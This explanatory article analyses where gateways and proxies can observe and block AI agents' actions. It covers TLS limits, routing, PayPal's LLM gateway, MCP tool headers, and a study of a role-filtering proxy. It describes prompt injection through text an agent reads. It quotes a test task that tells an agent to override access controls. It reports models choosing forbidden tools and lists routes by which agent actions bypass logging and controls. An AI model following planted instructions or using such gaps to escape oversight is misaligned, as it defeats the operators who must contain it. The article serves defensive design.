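# LLM gateways, API gateways, tool gateways and forward proxies: what each can see and stop in an AI system's traffic

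## How an agent's actions leave the machine, and where an intermediary can stand

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by having a language model choose steps, such as running a command or searching the web, which ordinary software then carries out. Many of these steps send traffic to another machine. An organisation that runs agents can place an intermediary on the traffic's path, which is software that receives messages in transit and can record, change, refuse or forward them. A control point is a place on that path where software can do this before a message takes effect.

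Four main kinds of intermediary can sit between an agent and the services it uses. An LLM gateway handles calls to large language models (LLMs) and reads the prompts, responses, model names and token counts. Tokens are the small units of text that models process and providers bill for. A tool gateway controls which tools an agent may list and call. In practice it mostly handles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools offered by separate programs called MCP servers. An API gateway sits in front of an organisation's own HTTP APIs, the interfaces through which programs use its services, and checks callers and their requests before passing the requests on. A forward proxy makes outbound connections on a client's behalf to destinations the client names.

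The argument for putting controls outside the agent is that the agent's own behaviour can guarantee little. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents defences for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Text that such an agent reads, such as a log line or a support ticket, can redirect what it does next. The design therefore assumes the worst case, in which an attacker controls every tool and argument the agent picks, and relies on what the surrounding infrastructure can still prevent. The paper includes worked policies but does not measure how often attacks succeed against them.

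### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model in an HTTP request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a named tool with given arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

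In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's response contains a call to a tool named `shell`, with the command `cat README.md` and a working directory as arguments. The harness runs the command as a process on the user's machine and collects its output. The next request to the model includes both the call and the output, linked by a shared identifier.

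The model does not open connections or access files during this exchange. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude models likewise emit a structured request, and that either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation.

An intermediary's position determines when it sees an agent's action. Between the harness and the model, it can read a tool call before the tool runs and read the result in the next request. Between the tool and its destination, it sees the action itself. The model path seems the better place to observe, because Codex resends the whole conversation with each request instead of relying on the provider to store it. An intermediary there therefore receives a running record of the commands and their outputs.

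That account is incomplete, though. Some items, including the model's reasoning, carry encrypted content that the provider's server decrypts. More importantly, the account includes only what each tool reported back. If a test script contacts six servers and prints "passed", the model traffic contains the word "passed" but no record of those connections.

The tool list is also a poor guide to where network traffic goes. Bolin prints a sample with four entries: a shell that starts local processes, a planning tool that updates the agent's task plan, a web search that the provider supplies, and a weather forecast from an MCP server in the user's configuration. All four appear in the same list in one request, but they run in different places. Anthropic classifies its own tools by where they run, as client tools, which run in the customer's application, or server tools, which run on Anthropic's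 side.

### Twelve actions of a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent runs on a developer's machine inside a company. It has a shell, a browser and a few MCP servers, and during one task the following happens.

1. The harness calls the model through the endpoint in its configuration.
2. A script that the agent runs calls a model straight at a provider, with another API key (the secret that identifies an account).
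3. The harness calls a tool on a remote MCP server over HTTP.
4. The harness calls a tool on a local MCP server, a program on the same machine, and that server edits a file.
5. The same local server sends a request of its own to an outside API.
6. A shell command calls the company's own API.
7. A shell command calls a third party's API.
8. A package manager downloads a software package from a public registry.
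9. A `git push` sends code to a remote repository over SSH, an encrypted protocol for remote login and commands.
10. The machine looks up the network address behind a domain name, using the Domain Name System (DNS).
11. The model provider runs a web search on its own servers during a model call.
12. The agent submits a form on a website through a browser.

Nine of the twelve actions normally use HTTP. The push over SSH and the name lookup use other protocols, and the file edit needs no network because a harness usually talks to a local MCP server through standard input and output. The provider's web search uses HTTP, but the requests come from the provider's machines. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the results come back in the same response as the rest of the model's answer.

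The items on the list also don't match tool calls one to one. When a model runs a project's test suite, it makes a single call to the shell. The suite may then install a package (8), look up a dozen names (10) and query a model with a key from a forgotten settings file (2). The local server's outside request (5) has no tool call of its own either, because the model called the server's tool only for its stated function. A team that measures an agent's activity by counting tool calls will undercount it, possibly by a lot.

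### Proxy, gateway and tunnel

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains HTTP, defines the standard vocabulary for intermediaries. Its RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (2022), distinguishes three common forms.

A proxy is a message-forwarding agent that the client chooses, usually through local configuration rules. The client sends it a request that names the real destination, and the proxy tries to satisfy that request. Organisations have long routed their HTTP traffic through a common proxy for security checks or shared caching.

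A gateway, also called a reverse proxy, appears to the client as the destination server. It translates the client's request and forwards it, using any protocol, to one or more servers behind it. The client needs no information about those servers.

A tunnel is a blind relay that passes bytes between two connections without changing them. Once it is running, the IETF no longer considers it a party to the HTTP communication.

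One program can act in all of these roles and switch between them from request to request. A single request can also pass through several intermediaries in a row, each with a separate connection on either side, so an organisation can put more than one control point on the same path.

Product names fit these definitions loosely. An LLM gateway is a gateway in the IETF's sense, because the harness addresses it as if it were the model provider, but it depends on the client's configuration as a proxy does. Bolin explains that the Codex endpoint is a setting and can be any server that implements OpenAI's Responses API. Similarly, a tool gateway appears to the agent as an MCP server, but the agent reaches it because someone entered its address. An API gateway is in a stronger position because the company owns the API's domain name and can point it at the gateway. A caller who uses that name then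 reaches the gateway whatever settings the caller's machine has.

### What TLS hides

Most HTTP traffic now travels inside Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind `https` addresses. When a connection opens, the client and server agree on secret keys. The server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties a domain name to the server's public key. The client accepts the certificate only if it comes from an authority on the client's own trust list.

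From then on, TLS prevents anything in between from reading the requested page or function, the headers (including API keys), the body or the response. A device on the path can still see the network addresses, the port numbers, and the amount and timing of the data. It can usually see the server's domain name too, because clients normally send it unencrypted in their first message. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name if both ends support it.

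How much an intermediary can read depends on where the encrypted connection ends. A client using a gateway connects to the gateway's own address, so the encrypted connection ends there. The gateway holds a valid certificate for that address and decrypts the request as any server would, then opens a separate connection onward. This is how LLM gateways, tool gateways and API gateways can read requests in detail.

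To reach an `https` site through a forward proxy, a client sends the proxy a CONNECT request that specifies a host and port. The proxy then forwards data between the client and that destination, according to an IETF draft on proxying. RFC 9110, as quoted in *METHOD-CONNECT*, a page of compliance tests for web servers, limits the proxy to blind forwarding once the tunnel is up. The proxy can see that something on the developer's machine wanted `api.example.com` on port 443. But because the client and the destination set up TLS inside the tunnel, the proxy cannot tell a request that lists projects from one that deletes a project when both go to the same host.

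To read further, the proxy has to intercept TLS. It decrypts the traffic and re-encrypts it, using certificates from an authority that an administrator has added to the client's trust list. If the client doesn't trust that authority, it rejects the connection. TLS interception also doesn't let the proxy read the push over SSH (9), because SSH has its own encryption and its own way of verifying the server.

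### Cooperative and enforced routing

Traffic reaches an intermediary either because someone has configured the client to use it (cooperative routing) or because the network has no other route out (enforced routing). Configuring the client can mean, for example, changing the model endpoint in the harness's settings or setting the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable, which many command-line programs read.

Cooperative routing is easy to set up and works well for software that follows the setting, but it doesn't affect software that ignores it. The script with its own provider address and key (2) never reads the harness's configuration, so its model call goes straight to the provider. The setting is also stored on the machine where the agent works, often in a file that the agent's shell can edit. These weaknesses matter little to an organisation that wants to know what its cooperative developers spend on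 model calls, but they come close to ruling out cooperative routing for one that wants to contain a misdirected agent.

Podala Narasimha's network policy shows the enforced version. It is default-deny, meaning it blocks all traffic that no rule permits, and it lets the agent's container reach only the cluster's DNS service, the agent gateway on one port, and a single hostname at Amazon's Bedrock model service. The container has no route to the interface that controls the cluster, so the agent can change the cluster only through tool servers behind the gateway, which hold the necessary credentials. In such a network, the script with the other key can't connect to its provider unless that provider is the permitted one. Podala Narasimha adds that the rules have to identify outside services by name because their numeric addresses change.

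This policy lets the agent reach the model service directly, so its model calls need not cross the gateway, although the design allows a gateway there. Podala Narasimha lists the model endpoint among the remaining risks because whatever enters the agent's context goes to the provider by design. The policy also permits DNS lookups of any name.

The IETF also describes the interception proxy, which redirects outgoing traffic to itself without the client having chosen it. Corporate firewalls and public wireless networks commonly use one. The IETF is wary of these proxies because at the protocol level they look the same as an attacker on the path, and because they often introduce security flaws or break things by mishandling HTTP. If the redirected traffic is encrypted with TLS, the proxy still can't read it unless the client trusts the proxy. In practice, the two forms of routing work best together,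 with a client setting that sends legitimate traffic through the proxy and a network rule that blocks every other route out.

Even strict enforcement covers only the traffic that crosses the boundary where it is applied. The local file edit (4) never reaches a network boundary, and the provider's web search (11) starts on the provider's side of it.

### Three tests for a control point

How much control an intermediary has over an action depends on whether the action passes through it, whether it can read the action, and whether it can refuse the action before the action takes effect. If any of these conditions fails, there is a coverage gap.

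The questions adapt ideas from the 1970s, when the problem was several users sharing one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with machines whose users held different security clearances. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

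Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the demand for constant checking its current name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people are most inclined to switch checks off. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. Podala Narasimha applies the principle to agents, requiring every action to leave the agent's process through a channel that authenticates, authorises and logs it, with no path around that channel.

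Anderson gives an example of a system in which some actions bypassed the control point. A Honeywell computer of the time had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The system therefore had a monitor but did not always invoke it. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor would have satisfied the principle in theory, but the operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

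A local MCP server can put a coding agent in much the same position. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits access to files and the network. Bolin states that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own guardrails. When the local server edits a file (4) or contacts an outside API (5), it acts for the agent but outside those limits. By Anderson's reasoning, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Few organisations are likely to have examined their MCP servers that closely.

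Anderson did not separately require that the monitor be able to read what it checks. A mechanism inside the computer receives each reference unencrypted. An intermediary on a network may receive ciphertext, and then it can compare only the destination with its list. Reading only part of a call can also be insufficient. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent calls a tool that sets how many copies of a service should run. The agent is allowed to use this legitimate tool, but a value of zero takes the service down. A rule that also checks the arguments can stop a call that would pass a check of the tool's name alone. Neither rule can determine whether a permitted restart is a good idea.

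An intermediary also has to identify who sent each request. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that complete mediation needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and Anderson treated positive identification of all users as a precondition. Agents make this harder, because if the shell command that calls the company's API (6) uses the developer's own credentials, the request may look exactly like one the developer typed.

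Saltzer and Schroeder argued for basing access on permission. For a control point today, that means an allowlist, which permits the listed destinations, tools or models and refuses everything else by default. They reasoned that mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice. If an administrator leaves out a needed entry, work stops and someone complains, whereas a dangerous entry missing from a blocklist lets traffic through without anyone noticing.

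To stop an action, an intermediary must also refuse it before it takes effect. Podala Narasimha's gateway can hold a risky call until a human approves that exact call with those exact arguments. A control point that only writes a log offers weaker protection. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this as compromise recording, which provides reliable evidence of a breach instead of preventing it. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get at the papers but cannot hide the damage. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on compromise recording because a clever attacker can undo the traces. Putting the intermediary on a separate machine partly answers that objection, because the agent has no ready means of rewriting the log there, but logging still cannot bring back source code that has already been sent out over SSH.

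## LLM gateways: control over calls to models

An LLM gateway receives the requests that a harness would otherwise send straight to a model provider. Companies often install one for administrative reasons and gain some control over agents as a result. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe the gateway they built at the payments company PayPal. They write that when every application calls every provider directly, long-lived provider keys are scattered across applications, each application's code depends on one provider's API, and nobody has a common view of spending or data protection. Their account is detailed, but it is a company's description of its own system.

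### One request through PayPal's gateway

PayPal built the gateway on Envoy, a widely used proxy that other software can extend. Envoy calls a separate control service over the network for decisions that need a lookup, such as who the caller is or how much they have spent. A small filter inside Envoy processes the data itself, because a streamed response can arrive in thousands of pieces and the engineers did not want to make a network call for each one.

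Clients authenticate to the gateway with internal credentials, and none of them holds a provider's key. The harness of a developer's coding agent, for example, sends prompts to the gateway with a personal access token tied to the developer's corporate identity. Business applications have their own credentials, and platforms that act for a signed-in user present a signed, short-lived token that names the user.

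A request's headers arrive before its body. The URL path shows which API format the client uses, but the gateway also needs the model's name to decide where to send the request, and that name is in the body. Envoy therefore buffers the body, up to a size limit, and passes it to the control service.

The control service authenticates the caller, reads the model's name and looks it up in a registry of everything the gateway supports. It then checks the access rules, which are written for company leaders instead of teams. A rule for a leader applies to everyone who reports to that person, directly or indirectly, so employees' permissions change when they move departments, without anyone editing a policy. A caller who asks for a forbidden model gets the same "not found" error as one who asks for a model that doesn't exist, so nobody can discover a restricted release by guessing names.

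The service obtains the provider's credential only after the access check. It fetches any secrets from a managed store at run time and never returns the credential to the client.

Each spending limit covers a set of models over a day, a week or a month. Once a person's spending on those models in the current period reaches the limit, the service blocks their further requests to those models, while others stay available. PayPal keeps a separate running total for each person and model, so a monthly limit that an administrator creates mid-month also counts spending from earlier that month. The service updates the totals only when a response ends, because the cost isn't known before then. A request that starts just under the limit can therefore finish over it, and an agent that sends several requests at once could exceed it by more.

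The filter then translates the request into the provider's format. If the client and the provider use the same format, the bytes usually pass through unchanged. If they use variants of one format, the filter rewrites only the outer fields. Otherwise, it decodes the request into a common internal form and encodes it again. Providers keep adding fields to their APIs, so the filter counts the request fields it can't classify to alert engineers to them. These fields affect control as well as translation, because a gateway can't apply rules to fields it can't classify.

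As the response streams back, the filter translates each piece and extracts the provider's token counts. It passes on the counts in HTTP trailers, which are fields that follow the message body. The control service uses the counts to price the request and record the spending.

PayPal originally sent its usage records through a queue in the control service's memory, which lost records without warning when the queue filled up, a server shut down, or a client disconnected early. The company now writes the records to Envoy's access log, which also covers blocked and interrupted requests. An organisation that wants to use its gateway's log as evidence of what an agent did would need to prevent the same kind of loss, because otherwise a client could avoid being recorded by disconnecting at the right moment.

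Sasidharan and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled millions of requests and roughly 200 billion tokens a day, across more than 100 models. Their benchmark ran on two instances with four virtual processors each, at over 2,200 requests a second, and no request failed. The gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile.

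These are the company's own figures from a favourable test. The test replaced the model provider with a synthetic service that always took 110 milliseconds. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the control service could authenticate them from its cache. The benchmark covered authentication, model lookup, credentials and request rewriting, but measurement stopped when the response began, which excluded the translation of streamed output. According to the paper, production delay depends on which policies are on. Even several times the measured delay would be hard to notice in a model call that lasts seconds, so speed is a weak argument against this kind of gateway.

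### Why requests are a poor unit

Web services commonly limit how many requests a client may send in a given time. This works when requests cost about the same to serve, but model calls vary enormously. Providers charge by the token, and the price depends on the token's type. PayPal's registry has separate prices for input, output, cache reads and cache writes. The cache holds the provider's earlier work on the opening of a prompt, which makes the next request with the same opening cheaper. The cost of a request is the sum, over all token types, of the number of tokens times the price:

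cost = Σₖ nₖ × pₖ

Here nₖ is the number of tokens of type k and pₖ is their price in dollars per million, so the result is in millionths of a dollar. A model may also have a second set of prices for prompts above a certain length.

The following example uses invented prices to compare the cost of a short question with the cost of one late step in a coding agent's task, when the conversation has grown long.

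| Token type | Price per million tokens | Short question | Agent step, cache available | Agent step, cache expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $4.00 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cache read | $0.40 | 0 | 150,000 | 0 |
| Cache write | $5.00 | 0 | 6,000 | 156,000 |
| Output | $20.00 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| **Cost of the request** | | **$0.004** | **$0.158** | **$0.848** |

Each column is one request. A limit of 100 requests an hour would allow 40 cents' worth of short questions, or almost 85 dollars' worth of agent steps without a cache. Total tokens are a better measure of cost but still a rough one, because both agent steps involve 161,000 tokens and the one without a cache costs more than five times as much.

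The visible text is not a reliable guide to the number of billed tokens either. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, but the response counts as 32 output tokens because Anthropic also charges for the model's thinking. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the API inserts tool definitions into the prompt and bills for them as input, so a long tool list adds to the bill even when the agent calls none of the tools. PayPal's gateway compares the tools each client declares with the ones the model calls, and recommends which to remove.

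Defenders can also use token counts as a crude alarm. Unusual spending may point to an agent stuck in a loop or a stolen internal credential before anyone reads a prompt. But spending is a poor measure of harm, since one short command can delete a database.

### Screening prompts for sensitive data

Prompts at a payments company can contain personal and payment data. For uses that require it, PayPal's gateway applies data-loss prevention, searching outgoing content for sensitive values before it reaches a provider. Fixed patterns can't do this alone because whether a number is sensitive can depend on the surrounding text, so PayPal also uses a detection model that takes that text into account and runs inside its own network.

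Each use has a policy that tells the gateway what to do with a match:

- Block: the gateway refuses the whole request.
- Redact: it masks or removes the sensitive value and sends the rest. This can spoil the task, since a model can't apply an age limit to a masked date of birth.
- Pseudonymise: it replaces the value with a realistic substitute in the same format, then restores the original in the response. The provider never receives the original value, and the model still has something to work with.

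Sasidharan and colleagues state that detection is probabilistic and that its accuracy varies with the kind of data. They claim only that it reduces exposure, and they publish no detection rates. Any value the detector misses goes to the provider as if there were no policy.

A coding agent's prompts include file contents and command output as well as what the developer types, so an LLM gateway that screens prompts can catch a customer record printed by a shell command. If the same command also uploads the record to another server, the gateway can't catch that copy because the upload doesn't pass through it.

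Changing prompts can also break the client. Anthropic advises gateway operators to inspect requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, without modifying them. Anthropic's API checks some of the model's earlier thinking against the conversation that produced it, and can reject a request if a gateway has altered that conversation. Operators therefore need to test redaction and pseudonymisation with each client. Blocking a whole request is less precise, but it leaves permitted requests unchanged.

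### Proposed and executed tool calls

A tool call in a model's response is only a proposal until the harness runs it. That step changes files, sends messages or moves money, and it is the only part of the agent loop that doesn't pass through the gateway. The gateway can read the tool definitions, the proposed calls with their arguments, and the results as the client reports them.

A result is whatever text the application sends. In one example in OpenAI's guide, the model's final answer tells the user that it has sent an email to Bob, based only on the result that the application returned. If faulty code reported success after the mail server had rejected the message, the model would probably give the same answer. The gateway would record both the false result and the answer, so its log is better evidence of what the model was told than of what happened.

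The difference is larger for shell commands, because the gateway records the text of a command but not the network connections the command opens. The guide also shows a tool that accepts arbitrary Python code as its argument. A gateway can search this code for a forbidden address, but the program may read the address from a file or receive it from another server while it runs. Judging the call then requires predicting what the program will do from its text, often without the files it depends on.

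Some harnesses act without any structured tool call. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, one of which covers programs that extract instructions from the model's ordinary text. Its example is Aider, a coding assistant that parses the model's responses and edits files accordingly. A gateway rule that looks only for structured tool calls would miss those edits, even though the text passes through the gateway.

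The same paper groups proxies that handle only model traffic with harnesses that have no enforcement at all. The researchers based this classification on documentation and did not test such proxies. The classification is fair with respect to execution, because a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it, and tool executions don't pass through a model proxy. But it leaves out a gateway's influence on what the harness receives in the first place.

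A client can send more information with its requests. If an administrator turns the option on, Claude Code adds a header that lists which tools ran and how long each took. Anthropic warns operators not to treat a missing header as proof that no tool ran, because some kinds of request never carry it. The header covers at most 32 calls and contains no arguments or results. It may help with performance problems, but it is the client's own report and doesn't list the connections a tool made.

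A gateway often can't read the model's reasoning for proposing a command, so that reasoning can't replace these records. Claude's responses leave the thinking text empty unless the request asks for a summary, and OpenAI returns reasoning in encrypted form.

### Withholding a proposed call

If every model response passes through an LLM gateway, the gateway can remove a dangerous tool call before the harness receives it. The exception is a tool that the provider hosts, which may already have run by the time the response arrives. *Subjects, Not Authors (2026)*, a paper on governing agents that share data, uses the term "execution boundary" for the line between a model's decision and the resulting event, and describes that line as the only place where enforcement is possible. That claim is slightly too strong, because a gateway can remove calls before they reach the harness.

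Checking a tool call is simple when the response arrives in one piece. The gateway reads the tool's name and arguments and compares them with its policy. It then forwards the response, returns an error, or substitutes a message explaining the refusal.

Most interactive agents, however, stream their responses. In OpenAI's format, the first event for a tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments follow in fragments, and a final event contains the complete call. The gateway can enforce a ban on a tool at the first event, but to enforce a rule about arguments it has to wait for the relevant fragments. For example, if the policy lets an agent push code only to the company's own repositories, the early fragments may contain `git push`, but the gateway can't decide until the fragment with the destination arrives.

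A gateway could forward ordinary text as it arrives and hold back only the events that belong to a tool call. The delay would be slight for a short shell command, but for a call that writes a long file, the user would have to wait while the model generates the whole file.

The gateway also has to keep the client's connection open in the meantime. According to Anthropic's documentation for gateway operators, Claude Code stalls if a gateway buffers an entire response, and gives up if no bytes arrive for too long. The gateway must therefore pass on the small keep-alive messages that the provider sends during pauses. To refuse a forbidden call, the gateway needs to give the client a complete, valid response without the call. If it cuts the stream off mid-call instead, Claude Code treats the missing ending as a dropped connection and may send the request again. Removing the call also means that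 later requests will contain the edited conversation, which the API may reject for the same reason that redaction is risky.

PayPal chose speed, so by default streamed responses don't wait for the control service. The filter reports in the trailers, after the last piece of the response, which tools the model called. By then the harness may already have started the command, so the tool names are useful for audits and for trimming tool lists, but not for stopping calls. PayPal has a separate platform for controlling access to tools over MCP.

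A gateway can also change the request before it reaches the model, either by deleting a tool from its list of tools or by using an OpenAI setting that restricts the model to some of them. This suits narrow tools, such as one that issues refunds. It is little help with a coding agent's shell, because the same tool runs both harmless and destructive commands, and removing it would stop the agent from doing most of its work.

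An LLM gateway is a practical place to halt an agent after a bad tool call, provided the agent has no other route to a model. The harness must send the call's result to the model before the agent can choose another step, and the gateway can refuse that request. The refusal can't undo the completed action or stop a background process that a command has already started.

### Model calls that go elsewhere

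*Philosophy*, a page by the LLM gateway maker Cloud APIM, argues for central control on the premise that every request to a provider passes through the gateway. Configuration alone doesn't guarantee this. A developer connects Claude Code to a gateway by setting two environment variables, one for the gateway's address and one for a credential. Anthropic notes that if the developer sets them in a terminal, they apply only to that session and the programs started from it. An editor opened from the desktop doesn't receive them, so Claude Code inside that editor may contact the provider directly, even though the developer didn't intend to bypass the gateway.

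Administrators can prevent that mistake with a managed setting from Anthropic that makes the gateway the only model destination Claude Code may use on a machine. The setting has no effect on a script that calls a provider with its own key (action 2 in the earlier list). Keeping company keys from developers makes such scripts less likely, but a developer can still use a personal account.

Even a correctly configured client sends some traffic around the gateway. Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly to check whether its fast mode is available and to check that domains are safe before its web-fetching tool visits them. An administrator who blocks all direct traffic to Anthropic will therefore break small features, although model calls will continue to work.

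Locally run models are harder for a gateway to cover. Many models have openly available weights, the numbers that define a trained model, and a developer can run a small one on a laptop. A script then sends its prompt to another program on the same machine, so nothing reaches the network. The tool calls this model proposes can have the same effects as a hosted model's, but the gateway has no record of them. Toyoda and colleagues list contact with a local helper program as one of the paths that escape every design they considered that runs outside the operating system's kernel, the core that manages programs and hardware. They derived this from analysis and did not test it.

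An LLM gateway can control only the calls routed through it, regardless of who owns the model. PayPal runs open-weight models on its own servers behind the same gateway as the commercial models, so the gateway's access rules and budgets also apply to employees who use the open-weight ones.

### Conversation history on the provider's servers

An LLM gateway sees the most of what an agent does when the client resends the entire conversation with each request, as Codex does. The major providers now offer ways to avoid resending it.

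With OpenAI's Responses API, a client can send only the new message and the previous response's identifier, and OpenAI supplies the earlier conversation. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default. A separate conversation object can hold the history without that limit. In OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode*, the client keeps one connection open and, for each turn, sends only the new items and an identifier.

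Google's *Interactions API*, which Google recommends for all new projects, also stores history by default and keeps it for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. Clients must still send the tool list and the system instruction with each request, so a gateway still receives those in full. Anthropic's API remains stateless by default, but a beta feature called message threads stores the conversation and lets later requests contain only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request.

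A gateway that judges each request alone is less effective when the provider stores the conversation history. A request might contain only an identifier and the words "yes, go ahead", while the provider holds the plan the user is approving. A data-loss detector then lacks the surrounding text it needs to tell a harmless number from a sensitive one. Cost estimates based on request size also fail, because OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input in the chain. The gateway has to rely on the token counts in the response instead.

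A gateway that has handled every turn could rebuild the conversation by matching identifiers in its own log. It would have to keep the content of prompts and responses, which would create a new store of sensitive data. PayPal's metrics service, by contrast, derives its measurements from copies of the traffic and does not keep the text. The gateway's log will also lack any earlier turn that reached the provider by another route.

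A stricter gateway permits only requests that include their full history. It can reject any request that refers to stored history and require clients to turn storage off, which both OpenAI and Google allow. Developers lose some convenience, and on Google's API they also can't run long tasks in the background, which requires storage. Google also says that continuing from stored history makes its cache easier to use, so the stricter rule may raise the cost of long conversations.

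## Tool gateways: control over MCP tool calls

An LLM gateway sees a tool call only as the model's proposal. If an MCP server provides the tool, an organisation can put a tool gateway between the harness and that server. The tool gateway receives the actual call with its final arguments and can refuse it before the server acts. The result also returns through the tool gateway.

### Listing tools and calling one

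MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which each request contains a method, its parameters and an identifier that the response repeats. Suppose an MCP server manages a company's running services. The client, the part of the harness that handles MCP, sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. One of them is `scale_service`, which sets how many copies, or replicas, of a service run.

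If the model proposes running six copies of the checkout service, the client sends a `tools/call` request. Over HTTP it looks like this, without some metadata about the client:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: scale_service
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "scale_service",
            "arguments": {"service": "checkout", "replicas": 6}}}
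```

MCP has two standard transports. In the local one, stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess on its own machine (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). The client writes one JSON-RPC message per line to the server's standard input and reads replies from its standard output. These messages never cross a network, so a gateway on another machine doesn't receive them.

The other transport is Streamable HTTP. The server runs as an independent process, and the client sends every message as a separate POST request to one address. An administrator can put a gateway on this path by giving the client the gateway's address instead of the server's.

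### The 2026 headers

Until this year, an intermediary had to decrypt each request and parse its whole JSON body to learn which tool the client was calling. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, reports that in most cases it has seen, nobody wrote rules for MCP traffic when this was required, but it gives no count.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project changed this in its 28 July 2026 revision. Clients must now copy the method into the `Mcp-Method` header and the tool's name into `Mcp-Name`, as in the example above. A gateway can block `scale_service`, or limit how often an agent calls it, by matching a header. Servers must reject requests that lack these headers, so a proxy that strips unknown headers will break compliant clients, as the API gateway vendor Zuplo points out. The headers travel inside TLS, so a forward proxy that only relays an encrypted tunnel still can't read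 them.

The server acts on the body, and the headers are only a copy. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject the request if they differ. Servers on older revisions don't make this comparison. The specification advises gateways that enforce policy through headers to check the protocol version and reject requests that give an older version or none. This also blocks outdated clients. A gateway that parses the body itself doesn't depend on the server's check, but it does more work per request.

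Most arguments don't appear in the headers. An MCP server's developer can mark an argument to be copied into a header if it is text, a whole number or a true/false value. In the specification's example of a database tool, the client copies the region into a header but not the SQL query. A header rule could restrict that tool to one region, but it couldn't tell a query that reads a table from one that deletes it. For `scale_service`, the number of replicas would appear in a header only if the server's developer had marked it, and the gateway's operator may have no control over that.

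The revision also removed the opening handshake and the protocol's session identifier, so each request now carries the protocol version and client details. A gateway can judge a request without having seen the earlier ones. However, the client supplies its own name, so the gateway still needs a credential to identify the caller. If the gateway's rules depend on earlier calls, it also needs its own way to group requests into a session.

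### Filtering by role

A tool gateway can hide the tools that an agent has no permission to use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a proxy that does this. Each agent presents a signed token that contains its role, and a policy file maps roles to categories of tools, such as payments or analytics. When an agent requests the tool list, the proxy returns only the tools in the categories allowed for that agent's role.

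The proxy checks the category again when the agent calls a tool, because a model can name a tool that was never on its list, either by inventing the name or by taking it from text that an attacker planted. An agent might also call a tool after an administrator has withdrawn it, because the 2026 revision has servers specify how long clients may reuse a tool list. Servers also specify whether a list is safe to share across users. A gateway that filters by role needs to mark its filtered lists as private, or one user's client could receive another user's list.

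Uppala also tested whether instructions in the prompt could replace the proxy. The test used 507 tool definitions based on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and 200 handwritten tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool outside its role. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, fifty implied it, fifty claimed special authority, and fifty led up to it with a harmless request. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Each task gave the model between 71 and 182 tools to choose from.

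Each of three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received the full list of tools and no guidance. In the second, it received the same list, but the system prompt named the permitted tools and forbade the rest. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Policy in the prompt | Proxy |
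|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros in the proxy column follow from the design, as Uppala acknowledges, because a model can't select a tool that isn't on its list. That column therefore isn't evidence in the way the other two are.

The figures for the prompt are probably too high for ordinary use, because the test forced the models to call a tool. In another test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the prompt as a control, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Uppala doesn't report how often the models chose forbidden tools on the original tasks when they could decline. Still, Llama followed the prompt best in the first test and declined least often in the second,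 which supports the paper's argument that an operator can't easily predict how well a model will comply.

The study tested only one prompt template, and none of the three models is among today's strongest. A better prompt or a newer model might improve the results a lot, but an operator would have to test each combination again, whereas the proxy's guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

The proxy denied no permitted calls across 140 legitimate requests. The shorter tool list had mixed effects on the models' choices. Compared with the prompt, it raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%.

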